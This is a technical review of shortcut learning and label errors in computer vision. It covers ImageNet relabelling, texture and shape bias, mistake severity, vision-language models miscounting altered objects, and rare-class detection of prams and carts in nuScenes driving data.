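A year later, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a network with a top-5 error of 4.94%, the first published result below the human error of 5.1%. The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the human figure, which is about one percentage point either way for a sample of 1,500 images. The researchers warned that the result did not show that machine vision is better than human vision in general.

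Later networks passed the best human labeller by a clearer margin, but not on everything. Vasudevan and colleagues compared two classifiers with the best of five people on 1,000 pictures, accepting any label that fitted an object in the picture:

| | All classes | Living things | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best person | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |

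The person still scored 0.2 points higher than Greedy Soups on man-made objects, the group that matters more on a road, but that lead is too small to mean much.

### How many of the remaining errors are real

The organisers of the ImageNet competition estimated that 99.7% of its labels were right. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) rechecked the labels of the validation pictures. Six classifiers proposed labels, and people judged the proposals wherever the classifiers disagreed. The new labels, known as ReaL, removed more than half of the original labelling mistakes. Some classifiers already agreed with ReaL more often than the original labels did. Classifiers that scored better on the original labels still tended to score better on ReaL, but this correlation had weakened over time.

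Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed 676 apparent mistakes by ViT-3B and found that 378 were real. They judged 155 of those, or about 41%, to be major, meaning that a person who understood the classes would find them obviously wrong. Fewer than a quarter of the apparent mistakes were therefore major. One of these was a picture of dough labelled "jigsaw puzzle". They judged the kuvasz labelled "Great Pyrenees" to be a minor mistake.

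The panel checked the pictures carefully. When the classifier labeled a yellow car "taxi" and only the color suggested it was one, the reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis and found that the label was right. But the five reviewers were not experts on dogs. They also checked only pictures on which a classifier disagreed with the accepted labels, so they would have missed any wrong label that the classifier reproduced.

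The 2026 relabelling by Volkov and colleagues suggests that classifiers often repeat ImageNet's wrong labels. The strongest ImageNet classifier they tested, EVA-02, scored 91.3% on the original labels and 91.4% on the corrected ones. On pictures with a single class and a correct original label, it scored 96.9%. Another 4,150 pictures contain an ImageNet object but have a wrong original label. EVA-02 gave a correct label for about a third of these, and its total score on the original labels implies that it gave the wrong original label for at least another third. It may have learned these errors from the training pictures, or the same resemblance between classes may have misled both the classifier and the people who labelled the pictures.

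Vision-language models did worse on ImageNet's list. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, scored 72.5% on the original labels and 77.6% on the corrected ones. It gained more from the corrections than classifiers trained on ImageNet did, which fits the idea that those classifiers have partly learned to reproduce the dataset's mistakes.

Relabelling does not settle every case. Volkov and colleagues' annotators were not wildlife experts either, and when GPT-4o disagreed with them in an earlier trial on difficult pictures, they accepted or adopted its answer about half the time. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), which reports that trial, relabelled 625 classes. These included the dog breeds but left out most fine distinctions between wild animals, which were considered too hard to annotate.

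Choosing test pictures because classifiers get them wrong can increase the share with wrong labels. ImageNet-Hard consists of pictures from several datasets that a whole group of classifiers got wrong, and *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% to 44% of them are mislabeled. The same audit found no unusually high share of wrong labels in ImageNet-A, another difficult set, so choosing pictures this way doesn't always make a test unreliable. But readers can't tell much about a classifier from a low score on ImageNet-Hard until someone has checked the labels.

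### Texture or shape

A classifier that uses only the animal in an image can still rely on different features, such as its outline or its fur. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues argued that convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which include ResNet-50, depend mainly on surface patterns, while people depend on shape.

One experiment used style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture with the texture of another. The best-known example has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. The researchers showed such pictures to people and neural networks and recorded whether each answer matched the shape or the texture. People's answers mostly matched the shape, while the networks' answers mostly matched the texture.

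*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that a network that favours one cue when forced to choose between two may not depend on that cue in ordinary pictures. The paper also reports faults in the test pictures. The "texture" often included colours and pieces of outline from the second object, and it covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more space than the shape. Participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

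Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy survived. They used 800 pictures in 16 broad categories and tested 20 people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. A smoothing filter reduced texture while keeping most edges, and converting the picture to grey removed colour. The table shows the share of the original accuracy that remained:

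| | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Less texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The older ResNet-50 lost most of its accuracy when the shuffling destroyed local shapes, but far less when the filter reduced texture. Better training of the same type of network roughly halved the loss from shuffling. CLIP's results were the closest to those of people.

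These results undermine the claim that such networks are bound to prefer texture, but the tests don't compare shape and texture on equal terms. In the researchers' own checks on ImageNet pictures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. Some of the difference in accuracy may therefore come from removing more of the shape than of the texture. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces. Modern training often includes distortions similar to those in the tests, which could make networks trained that way look more robust than they are. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits.

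Both experiments used broad categories such as boats and chairs, whose outlines differ greatly. Burgert and colleagues also tested a network on Oxford-IIIT-Pet, a collection of cat and dog breeds, and again found that disrupting shape hurt its performance the most. It seems plausible that local shapes matter most when two breeds have nearly the same outline.

Whether reliance on texture counts as a shortcut depends partly on how "shortcut" is defined. An elephant's skin is part of the animal, while the snow behind a wolf is only background, so a network that recognizes elephants by their skin is using real evidence. That evidence fails only when something else has the same texture, or when the animal appears as a statue or a drawing.

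### How bad a mistake is

Ordinary accuracy counts a husky labelled "malamute" and a husky labelled "lorry" as equally wrong. To distinguish these errors, researchers arrange the classes in a tree and measure how far up they must go to find a category that contains both labels. The distance is 1 if two classes share a parent and 2 if they share only a grandparent. ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a database that already has this structure.

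WordNet's branches are long and uneven, so a simplified tree shows the idea better. In this tree, huskies and malamutes are "sled dogs", sled dogs and wolves are "canines", canines are "animals", and animals are "things". Lorries are "trucks", trucks are "road vehicles", road vehicles are "vehicles", and vehicles are "things".

| True class | Label given | Lowest group containing both | Distance |
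|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | Malamute | sled dogs | 1 |
| Husky | Wolf | canines | 2 |
| Husky | Lorry | things | 4 |

The last kind of mistake is rare. Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, found that in more than 98% of the errors of several networks, the network confused one natural thing with another or one man-made thing with another. *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?* (2022) grouped 253 classes into ten broad kinds. In its table, 97.74% of the entries in the row for dogs were dogs, 0.24% were cats and 0.07% were trucks.

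A program can use these distances when it chooses a label. Suppose it gives a picture shares of 0.40 for "lorry", 0.35 for "husky" and 0.25 for "malamute". The usual rule picks "lorry" because it has the highest share. But the expected distance is 0.60 × 4 = 2.40 for "lorry" and 0.40 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.85 for "husky". Choosing the label with the smallest expected distance gives "husky", which is less likely to be an absurd mistake.

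Average distance can be a misleading score, however. Suppose one classifier makes ten mistakes: six at distance 1, two at distance 2 and two at distance 4. Its average is 1.8. A second classifier makes the same ten mistakes and also labels 20 more huskies "malamute", each a mistake at distance 1. Its average is lower, about 1.3, even though it makes three times as many mistakes. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) found that some real methods lowered their average largely by adding mild mistakes in this way. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) therefore counts the mistakes at each distance separately.

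Researchers disagree about whether better classifiers also make milder mistakes. In *Making Better Mistakes*, Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) argued that errors had become rarer but were as likely as before to be absurd. They proposed two changes to the cross-entropy loss to take the tree into account. Peychev and colleagues later found that the share of severe errors drops clearly as accuracy rises, and drops further with more training data. Their evidence is broad, but they call an error severe when their program finds no milder explanation for it, rather than measuring distance in a tree. Vasudevan and colleagues found that major mistakes fell from 40.7% to 35.7% between their two classifiers, a change too small to rule out chance.

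WordNet distance also matches human judgement only loosely. The panel attributed 80.9% of the errors at distance 1 to fine distinctions, but also 54.3% of those at distance 3. It considered a goblet and a vase easy to confuse, even though they are 4 steps apart.

A tree that groups labels by meaning also doesn't show how serious a mistake is. If a sheep farmer's camera labels a wolf "husky", the error is serious even though the two labels are only 2 apart in the tree. Some driving benchmarks give partial credit for a label from the right group, which makes sense only if the car should treat everything in that group alike.

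## Whether vision-language models still take shortcuts

Vision-language models released in 2026 still often describe what is usual instead of what the picture shows, although training on more pictures has helped. Most of the classifiers in the earlier experiments learned a fixed list of labels from at most a little over a million pictures. Vision-language models learn from hundreds of millions or even billions, together with text from the web, and a collection that large includes plenty of cows on beaches.

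### How CLIP matches pictures with text

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet. One of CLIP's two networks turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns text into a list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a similarity score. Training compares every picture in a batch with every text in it, and adjusts both networks to raise the scores of the true pairs and lower the rest.

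To use CLIP as a classifier, someone writes a sentence such as "A photo of a polar bear" for each label, and the program picks the sentence with the highest score. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled training pictures for the task.

The background can affect the score just as it does in an ordinary classifier. Suppose the lists have only two entries, one for a bear's shape and one for snow. "Polar bear" has the list (1.0, 0.8), because most pictures with that caption showed snow, and "brown bear" has (1.2, 0.1). A bear on snow, (1, 1), scores 1.8 for "polar bear" and 1.3 for "brown bear". A polar bear on grass, (1, 0), scores 1.0 for "polar bear" and 1.2 for "brown bear", so the program labels it "brown bear".

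The 2021 paper reported that zero-shot CLIP models were much more robust than ImageNet-trained models of equal accuracy. But such comparisons mostly used variants of ImageNet designed around the weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) set out to build a test around CLIP's weaknesses instead.

### Polar bears on grass

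The researchers collected recent photographs of animals from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings. They removed unclear or wrongly labelled pictures and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran one CLIP model on the pictures, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as possible labels, and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each animal, they called the photographs with the highest-accuracy background "easy" and those with the lowest-accuracy background "hard". The easy background was usually the more common one. The resulting dataset, CounterAnimal, has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 kinds of animal.

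The CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees. Wang and colleagues then tested many other models on the same pictures:

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used to select the pictures) | 400 million pairs | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
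| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 400 million pairs | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 2 billion pairs | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (larger) | 2 billion pairs | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 1 billion filtered pairs | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Five times as much data barely reduced the drop for ViT-B/16. A larger network helped more, and so did filtering the data for quality.

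The ImageNet models lost less accuracy than CLIP models of similar size, which surprised the researchers. But the comparison was biased against CLIP, because they had chosen the pictures by one CLIP model's mistakes. *From What to How* (2025) used a test with the opposite bias, since it included 50 of the shortcuts Neuhaus and colleagues had found in ImageNet classifiers. On that test, CLIP resisted shortcuts better than ordinary classifiers did. Each kind of model evidently has its own shortcuts, so a test built from one model's errors is a poor way to rank the others. CLIP was also easily misled by ambiguous names, such as "crane", and by writing in the picture, a weakness that a classifier with a fixed list of labels doesn't have.

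Backgrounds may not explain the whole drop on CounterAnimal. A vulture against the sky is usually flying, while one in a tree is perched, so the animal's pose changes along with its surroundings. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), isolating the animal from its background hardly changed the drop for some CLIP models. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of the drop to viewpoint, the size of the animal in the picture and confusion between similar species. Waterbirds avoids this problem by pasting cut-out birds onto different backgrounds, but OpenAI's CLIP still did worse when the background didn't match the bird. It recognised 88.3% of water birds on water and 70.1% on land, according to *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022).

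Wang and colleagues also explain why matching pictures to captions offers no special protection. They analysed a simplified CLIP that minimises

loss = average of (sᵢⱼ − sᵢᵢ) over all mismatched pairs + a penalty on large weights

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between picture i and text j. Anything in a picture that helps to single out its caption lowers this loss, whether or not the caption mentions it. The researchers proved that if a background nearly always accompanies an animal, varies little and is prominent enough, the model learns to match the background with the animal's name. With two classes, their formula implies that such a model gets at least about half of the pictures with the wrong background wrong, which is no better than guessing.

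The proof covers only linear networks, so the researchers also trained CLIP further on images of objects on coloured backgrounds, where each class appeared most often on one colour. CLIP was no more robust than a model they had trained with ordinary labels, even when the captions named the background colour.

These CLIP models are several years old. The newer models that people use as assistants combine an image network with a large language model and answer questions in words. Wang and colleagues tested two early ones, MiniGPT4 and LLaVA-1.5, by asking them to choose from 20 labels. The models' accuracy fell by only 8.3 and 10.0 points from the easy pictures to the hard ones, but they recognised fewer than half the animals even in the easy pictures.

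### Umbrellas in the sunshine

A conversational model has no fixed list of classes whose backgrounds researchers could check one by one. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, therefore started from a model's mistakes and worked backwards:

1. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures from existing tests. It got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o picked out 1,717 errors that a misleading feature might explain, and people confirmed 194 of them.
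3. For each of these, an image generator drew ten scenes with the suspected feature and ten without it. The correct answer was the same in both sets.
4. The researchers kept a case only if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

This left 124 cases. In one, a model sees a person with an umbrella and answers that it is raining, although the sun is visibly shining. In another, it reports that someone with ski poles is skiing, when the person is only walking. The researchers tested 15 models on the original photographs, on the generated scenes with the misleading feature and on ordinary questions from the same sources. These are some of the results:

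| Model | Original photographs | Generated scenes | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

No model did better than random guessing on the original photographs. This was guaranteed for GPT-4o, because the researchers had kept only photographs it got wrong. The other models' scores are more informative. Models from different companies tended to choose the same wrong answers, though they could easily have made different mistakes.

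Not all 124 cases are shortcuts in the strict sense. Some are errors of "visual resemblance", such as mistaking a mannequin for a real person. The two largest categories involve objects that often occur together and scenes in which the most prominent object draws attention away from the one in question.

Asking GPT-4o to describe possible misleading features before answering raised its accuracy on the photographs from 16.1% to 41.9%. Training helped more. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated pictures for some of the cases and tested it on photographs for the others. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, so what it learned carried over to shortcuts it had not seen in that training. But its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%.

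Yang and colleagues suggest that models rely on shortcuts for part of their ordinary performance. The gain may also have come from the model simply learning to avoid tempting answers, since these were wrong in every training example. That would help on misleading pictures but hurt on ordinary ones, where the obvious answer is usually right. Mixing ordinary questions into the training produced a compromise, in which the model scored 64.8% on the misleading photographs and 74.5% on ordinary questions.

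### Five-legged pumas

A vision-language model can use the animal itself as a shortcut, whereas the classifier in the husky experiment used the snow. If the model recognises a puma, it can answer "four" to a question about the number of legs without counting them in the image.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested this by altering familiar things. They had an image generator draw 91 kinds of animal and add one leg to each, then checked the results by hand. They also added a stripe to the Adidas logo, changed the number of stars on flags, removed chess pieces and added rows to game boards. They asked the models neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

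The researchers first showed five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) 66 unaltered pictures. All five identified every subject and correctly gave the usual count or answer. The next table shows their results on the test pictures, along with those of GPT-5, which the researchers added later.

| Subject | Five models, correct | Five models, usual answer | GPT-5, correct |
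|---|---|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.1% | 94.1% | 4.8% |
| Logos | 6.1% | 93.0% | 15.0% |
| Flags | 9.3% | 88.9% | 25.8% |
| Chess pieces | 26.3% | 67.9% | 84.7% |
| Game boards | 2.3% | 93.5% | 18.2% |
| Grids with one odd cell | 22.4% | 43.5% | 18.2% |
| Optical illusions | 50.9% | 49.1% | 48.5% |
| Average | 17.1% | 75.7% | 30.7% |

The illusions raise the averages because they require only a yes-or-no answer and half of them are unaltered. About three fifths of GPT-5's improvement came from chess.

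People find the legs easy to count. Vo and colleagues showed the animals to 78 volunteers, who counted correctly in 50% of the altered pictures after a fifth of a second and in 93.8% after two seconds. They also showed the five models the original and the altered animal side by side and asked whether the two had the same number of legs. The models correctly answered "no" only 11.8% of the time.

The information may nevertheless be inside the models. The researchers trained a logistic regression on the output of the image network in LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model. The regression distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals with 95.3% accuracy, while the full model got only 49.7% right because it almost always answered "four". Kirichenko and colleagues had found a similar gap in networks trained on Waterbirds. But the logistic regression could also have used a shortcut. Presumably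 only the five-legged pictures were edited, and the editing may have left traces unrelated to legs.

Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17.1% to 38.1%. For the animals, this seems to have left little more than the legs, so part of the gain may have come from making the animal harder to recognise. Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge raised accuracy by only 1.9 points.

Tools that let a model crop and enlarge a picture made little difference overall, because o4-mini used them on only 30% of the questions. It answered 52% of those questions correctly. Moondream, a tiny model that counts objects by marking their positions, counted the legs correctly in 74.4% of the altered animals. Locating each leg evidently helps more than using a larger model.

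### Models of 2026

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of test on a larger scale, with 16 models and 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures. The models include OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Sonnet 5. The altered pictures include a rabbit with four ears and a car with six wheels. Each question had four possible answers.

On average, the models got 91.6% right on normal pictures and 49.5% on altered ones, while people got 98.9% and 97.5%. Sonnet 5 scored highest on normal pictures, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. Two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, did better on the altered pictures, with 64.6% and 62.1%. In 77% of the errors on altered pictures, the model gave the usual number. If the models were merely bad at counting, their wrong answers should have been more varied.

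The average of 49.5% can't be compared directly with the previous year's 17.1% because the tests differ too much. The newer test offers four choices, so guessing alone would give 25%. When the models had to supply the number themselves, they still averaged 46.8%, which suggests that the choice of objects and alterations also made the newer test easier.

The models overlooked missing parts far more often than extra ones. They gave the usual number for 64% to 67% of the pictures with something removed, but for only 22% to 36% of those with something added. A missing part can matter a lot on the road, for instance when a trailer has lost its lights. Questions about edited still pictures can't establish how often a model in a car would make such an error.

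Alzahrani and colleagues had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. Switching it on in four open models raised accuracy on altered pictures by 3.8 points. Warning the models that some pictures had been altered raised it by 4.3 points, and so did blurring everything except the parts to be counted. These gains are small compared with the 48-point gap between models and people.

Vision-language models do not always make use of a closer view. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave models enlarged views of the altered part of a picture. This helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but several open models improved little on average or even got worse. Without the enlarged views, GPT-5's accuracy was 78.3% on normal pictures and 46.7% on altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 70.7% and 46.6%. The researchers deliberately made the task harder by reminding the models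 of the usual answer before each question.

Scores on the test by Vo and colleagues have risen sharply. The leaderboard site AnotherWrapper (2026) listed ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro first in October 2026, with 83.6%, compared with 30.7% for GPT-5 a year earlier. A model can evidently learn to count what is actually in a picture. But the test has been public since 2025, and developers may have trained their models on similar pictures. CounterCount's results suggest that the improvement does not extend to every current model or every kind of alteration.

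In the extreme case, models answer questions about pictures they were never given. The Decoder, an online magazine, reports a test in which researchers asked 200 such questions. The models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details in more than 60% of cases. The rate was 90% to 100% when the researchers added instructions of a kind common in evaluations. A model that can answer without a picture may also get a normal test question right without relying on what the picture shows.

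### Diluted or replaced

These results may mean that models rely less on shortcuts when their training data are larger and more varied. The web has pictures of polar bears in zoos and on bare rock, so snow predicts the animal less reliably than it would in a small collection. The better scores of large CLIP models on CounterAnimal fit this explanation, although data quality and network size mattered more than the amount of data. The training experiment on SpuriVerse also supports it, since training on one set of misleading features helped with others. But the SpurLens tests of Qwen3.5 showed that the old kind of shortcut persists.

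The other reading is that larger models replace visible shortcuts with learned expectations about what is usually true of a thing. Vo and colleagues found some support for this among open models, where the larger version of a model gave the usual answer more often than the smaller one (67.9% against 52.6% for Qwen2.5-VL). Alzahrani and colleagues found the opposite in most of the newer families they tested, so size itself is probably not the cause.

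A model's prior expectations are harder to detect than its reliance on snow or a watermark. An explanation map for the five-legged puma might highlight the puma, which looks like a reasonable basis for an answer. The search methods that worked for ImageNet also started from a known list of classes. *SPELUNKA* (2026), which proposes a way to search without a defined classification task, notes that researchers do not know in advance all the associations a vision-language model has learned. To test an expectation, they have to think of it first and then produce a picture that violates it.

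The two readings are compatible because some exceptions are much rarer than others. More pictures can weaken the link between polar bears and snow, since some polar bears are found without snow, but they can do little about the link between pumas and four legs, since almost every puma has four. Collecting more ordinary pictures therefore helps least with the rarest exceptions, which somebody has to create or search for.

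## Shopping carts and prams in driving data

Researchers can at least partly answer Haas's question about shopping carts and prams with nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings from 2020. People drew a labeled three-dimensional box around each object of interest in its scenes, including prams and carts, so researchers can check how well a detector finds each and whether it confuses them.

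### What the standard benchmark leaves out

Every object in nuScenes belongs to one of three groups (vehicles, pedestrians and movable objects), each divided into finer classes. Prams have their own class, "stroller", in the pedestrian group. Shopping carts are in the movable objects group, where they share the class "pushable-pullable" with hand trucks, luggage and rubbish bins.

Most published scores for nuScenes leave out prams and pushable objects such as shopping carts, because the standard benchmark covers only ten common classes. It also merges adults, children, construction workers and police officers into one "pedestrian" class. In *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection*, Peri, Dave and colleagues (2022) criticised this approach and proposed scoring 18 classes separately. The "long tail" is the many kinds of object that each appear rarely.

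| Object | Class in nuScenes | Labelled examples | Standard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | adult | over 50,000 | merged into "pedestrian" |
| Child | child | under 5,000 | merged into "pedestrian" |
| Pram | stroller | under 5,000 | ignored |
| Shopping cart | pushable-pullable | 5,000 to 50,000 | ignored |

Because adults are by far the most common pedestrians, a detector can score well on the merged class while missing most of the children. Average accuracy on Waterbirds had the same problem, since high accuracy on the large groups hid failures on the small ones. The most common of the 18 classes has 1,670 times as many examples as the rarest. The KITTI and Waymo driving datasets label only three common classes, so they can't be used to study rare ones.

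### How average precision works

The detectors in these studies use cameras, lidar or both. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points without colour. It locates objects accurately, but a small or distant object may produce only a few points.

Average precision (AP) scores a detector on one class from 0 to 100. To compute it for prams, the test program ranks all "stroller" detections from the highest score to the lowest. A detection is correct if its centre lies close enough to the centre of a labelled pram. At each correct detection, the program notes the precision, which is the share of detections so far that were correct. In simplified form,

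AP = 100 · (sum of these precisions) / (number of labelled prams)

A pram the detector never finds adds nothing to the sum. The nuScenes test calculates this sum for four distance limits (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres) and averages the results.

Suppose a test contains two prams and the ranked detections are right, wrong, right. The precisions at the two correct detections are 1/1 and 2/3, which average to an AP of 83. If three false detections come before the two correct ones, the precisions are 1/4 and 2/5, and AP is only 33. The detector finds both prams in each case. A detector with an AP of 45 may therefore find many more than 45% of prams, but also report prams where there are none.

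### From 0.1 to 45.4

Peri and colleagues trained CenterPoint, a widely used lidar detector, on all 18 classes. It scored 81.2 on adults and 0.1 on prams. They then improved it in three steps. Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*, developed a better way to combine lidar with cameras, and the 2026 version of their paper reports much higher scores:

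| Detector | Adult | Child | Stroller | Pushable-pullable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint, standard design | 81.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 21.7 |
| With one output stage for all classes | 86.3 | 0.1 | 4.3 | 32.7 |
| Also trained on the groups | 86.9 | 0.1 | 8.7 | 36.8 |
| Also filtered with a camera | 86.6 | 5.3 | 31.6 | 39.3 |
| Ma and colleagues, 2026 version | 89.2 | 32.1 | 45.4 | 57.2 |

The score of 0.1 is partly due to an awkward design. CenterPoint normally sorts classes of similar size and shape into sets and gives each set its own output stage, but with 18 classes, prams ended up in a set with debris and emergency vehicles. Using one output stage for all the classes raised the score to 4.3 with the same training data.

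In the second step, the detector learned to give each pram three labels from the tree: "stroller", "pedestrian" and "object". It scores each label separately instead of dividing a total of 1 among them, as softmax does, so a high score for "pedestrian" doesn't lower the score for "stroller". This approach is meant to let rare classes benefit from features the network has learned from common classes in the same group.

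Even so, lidar alone scored no higher than 8.7. Peri and colleagues note that people also struggle to recognise prams in lidar points. More examples would probably help too. On Argoverse 2, another driving dataset, CenterPoint averaged 30.2 on the rare classes, compared with 3.5 on nuScenes. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of examples per rare class, though the two datasets also have different classes.

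### Combining lidar and camera

A camera image has colour and far more detail than a lidar scan. It is also easier to label, because drawing a flat box on a picture takes less work than fitting a three-dimensional one. An image detector can therefore learn from large collections of ordinary photographs before it is trained on any driving data. However, it can only estimate distance.

The camera filter of 2022 used this in a simple way. It kept a lidar detection only if an image detector had found an object of the same class nearby, and deleted the rest. This removed many false prams, but it couldn't correct a wrong label. The newer method can:

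1. A lidar detector places three-dimensional boxes in the scene, each with a label and a score.
2. An image detector draws flat boxes on the camera pictures, also with labels and scores.
3. The program projects the lidar boxes onto the pictures and pairs boxes that overlap enough.
4. If the labels in a pair differ, it keeps the lidar box but takes the label and score from the camera.
5. If the labels agree, it combines the two scores.
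6. It multiplies the score of an unpaired lidar box by 0.4 and deletes an unpaired camera box.

The fifth step uses a rule from probability theory:

p(c | camera, lidar) ∝ p(c | camera) · p(c | lidar) / p(c)

Here c is the class, p(c) is the probability of that class before any sensor data is used, and ∝ means "proportional to". Suppose one object in ten is a pram, and for a given object the camera gives a pram probability of 0.6 and the lidar gives 0.3. The value for "pram" is 0.6 · 0.3 / 0.1 = 1.8, and the value for "not a pram" is 0.4 · 0.7 / 0.9 = 0.31. Dividing 1.8 by the sum of the two values gives a pram probability of 0.85. This is higher than either sensor's probability because both are well above the initial 0.1.

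The rule assumes that the two sensors' results are independent for a given class. This is only approximately true, since a parked van can hide a pram from both.

Most of the gain came from the camera. Averaged over the six rarest classes, AP was 4.3 for lidar with group training. Adding the image detector raised it to 16.9, extra training pictures to 23.5, and better ways of combining the scores to 29.2. Feeding data from both sensors into a single network does not necessarily work as well. One such detector from 2026, CCF, scored 79.8 on common classes but 9.2 on the rare ones.

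Ma and colleagues also cut out the part of the picture inside each lidar box and trained a classifier on the cut-outs. The result was 5.2 points worse than lidar alone, averaged over all classes. They suspect that the classifier needed the surroundings, which the cut-outs leave out. For prams, these could include the pavement and the adult holding the handle. An image detector that depends on them has learned a shortcut, and might do worse on a pram standing alone in the road. Neither study tested this, and the ordinary nuScenes test would probably not reveal it.

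The method also depends on knowing exactly how the camera and the lidar are aligned. Random rotation errors on the scale of one degree lowered the average over all classes from 57.0 to 54.3, while position errors of a few centimetres made almost no difference. The method is also slow, taking 360 milliseconds on powerful graphics cards to process one moment of driving, and a car at 50 km/h travels five metres in that time. However, nobody had optimised this research code for use in a vehicle.

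### What perfect camera boxes would change

To find out where the remaining errors came from, Ma and colleagues replaced the image detector's output with the correct 2D boxes and labels and left the lidar detector unchanged.

| Classes | With the best image detector | With perfect image boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 80.7 | 85.9 |
| Medium | 64.0 | 73.9 |
| Rare | 29.2 | 73.6 |

The rare classes almost caught up with the medium ones. The method never adds three-dimensional boxes of its own, so the lidar detector must already have placed boxes on most of the rare objects. AP can't be higher than the share of objects found, so this share was at least 74% on average over the rare classes and distance limits. Lidar often detects an object that the camera then fails to identify.

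This is encouraging, because a car can avoid an obstacle without knowing what it is. But perfect boxes fix wrong labels, objects the image detector missed and false detections all at once, and the test doesn't separate these effects. The result is also only an average over six rare classes, so prams may have gained more or less than the others.

Another measurement supports this. When the exact class was ignored, CenterPoint found 95.5% of the objects in the pedestrian group and 90.7% of those in the movable group. Most objects in the pedestrian group are adults, so the first figure shows little about prams.

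Distance makes some rare classes much harder to detect. The combined method scored 37.0 on children within 30 metres and 1.5 on those further away. For adults, the scores were 90.2 and 63.9. Ma and colleagues suggest that children are hard to tell from adults because a child near the camera can look as tall in the picture as an adult further away. Prams scored about the same at both distances, 42.0 and 40.5, but these figures are probably not very stable because there are so few examples.

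### Do detectors confuse prams with carts?

Peri and colleagues devised a score that gives partial credit for a label from the right group, which provides a rough test of Haas's worry. The score has three levels, the first of which is ordinary AP. The second does not count a "stroller" detection as an error if it lands on another member of the pedestrian group, such as an adult. The third extends this to any labelled object, including a shopping cart.

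If the detector often labelled carts as prams, the score for prams should rise noticeably at the third level. For the best method, it hardly does:

| Class | Ordinary AP | Same group excused | All classes excused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroller | 45.4 | 48.3 | 48.6 |
| Pushable-pullable | 57.2 | 57.3 | 58.3 |
| Child | 32.1 | 44.7 | 44.9 |
| Construction worker | 63.9 | 73.5 | 76.5 |

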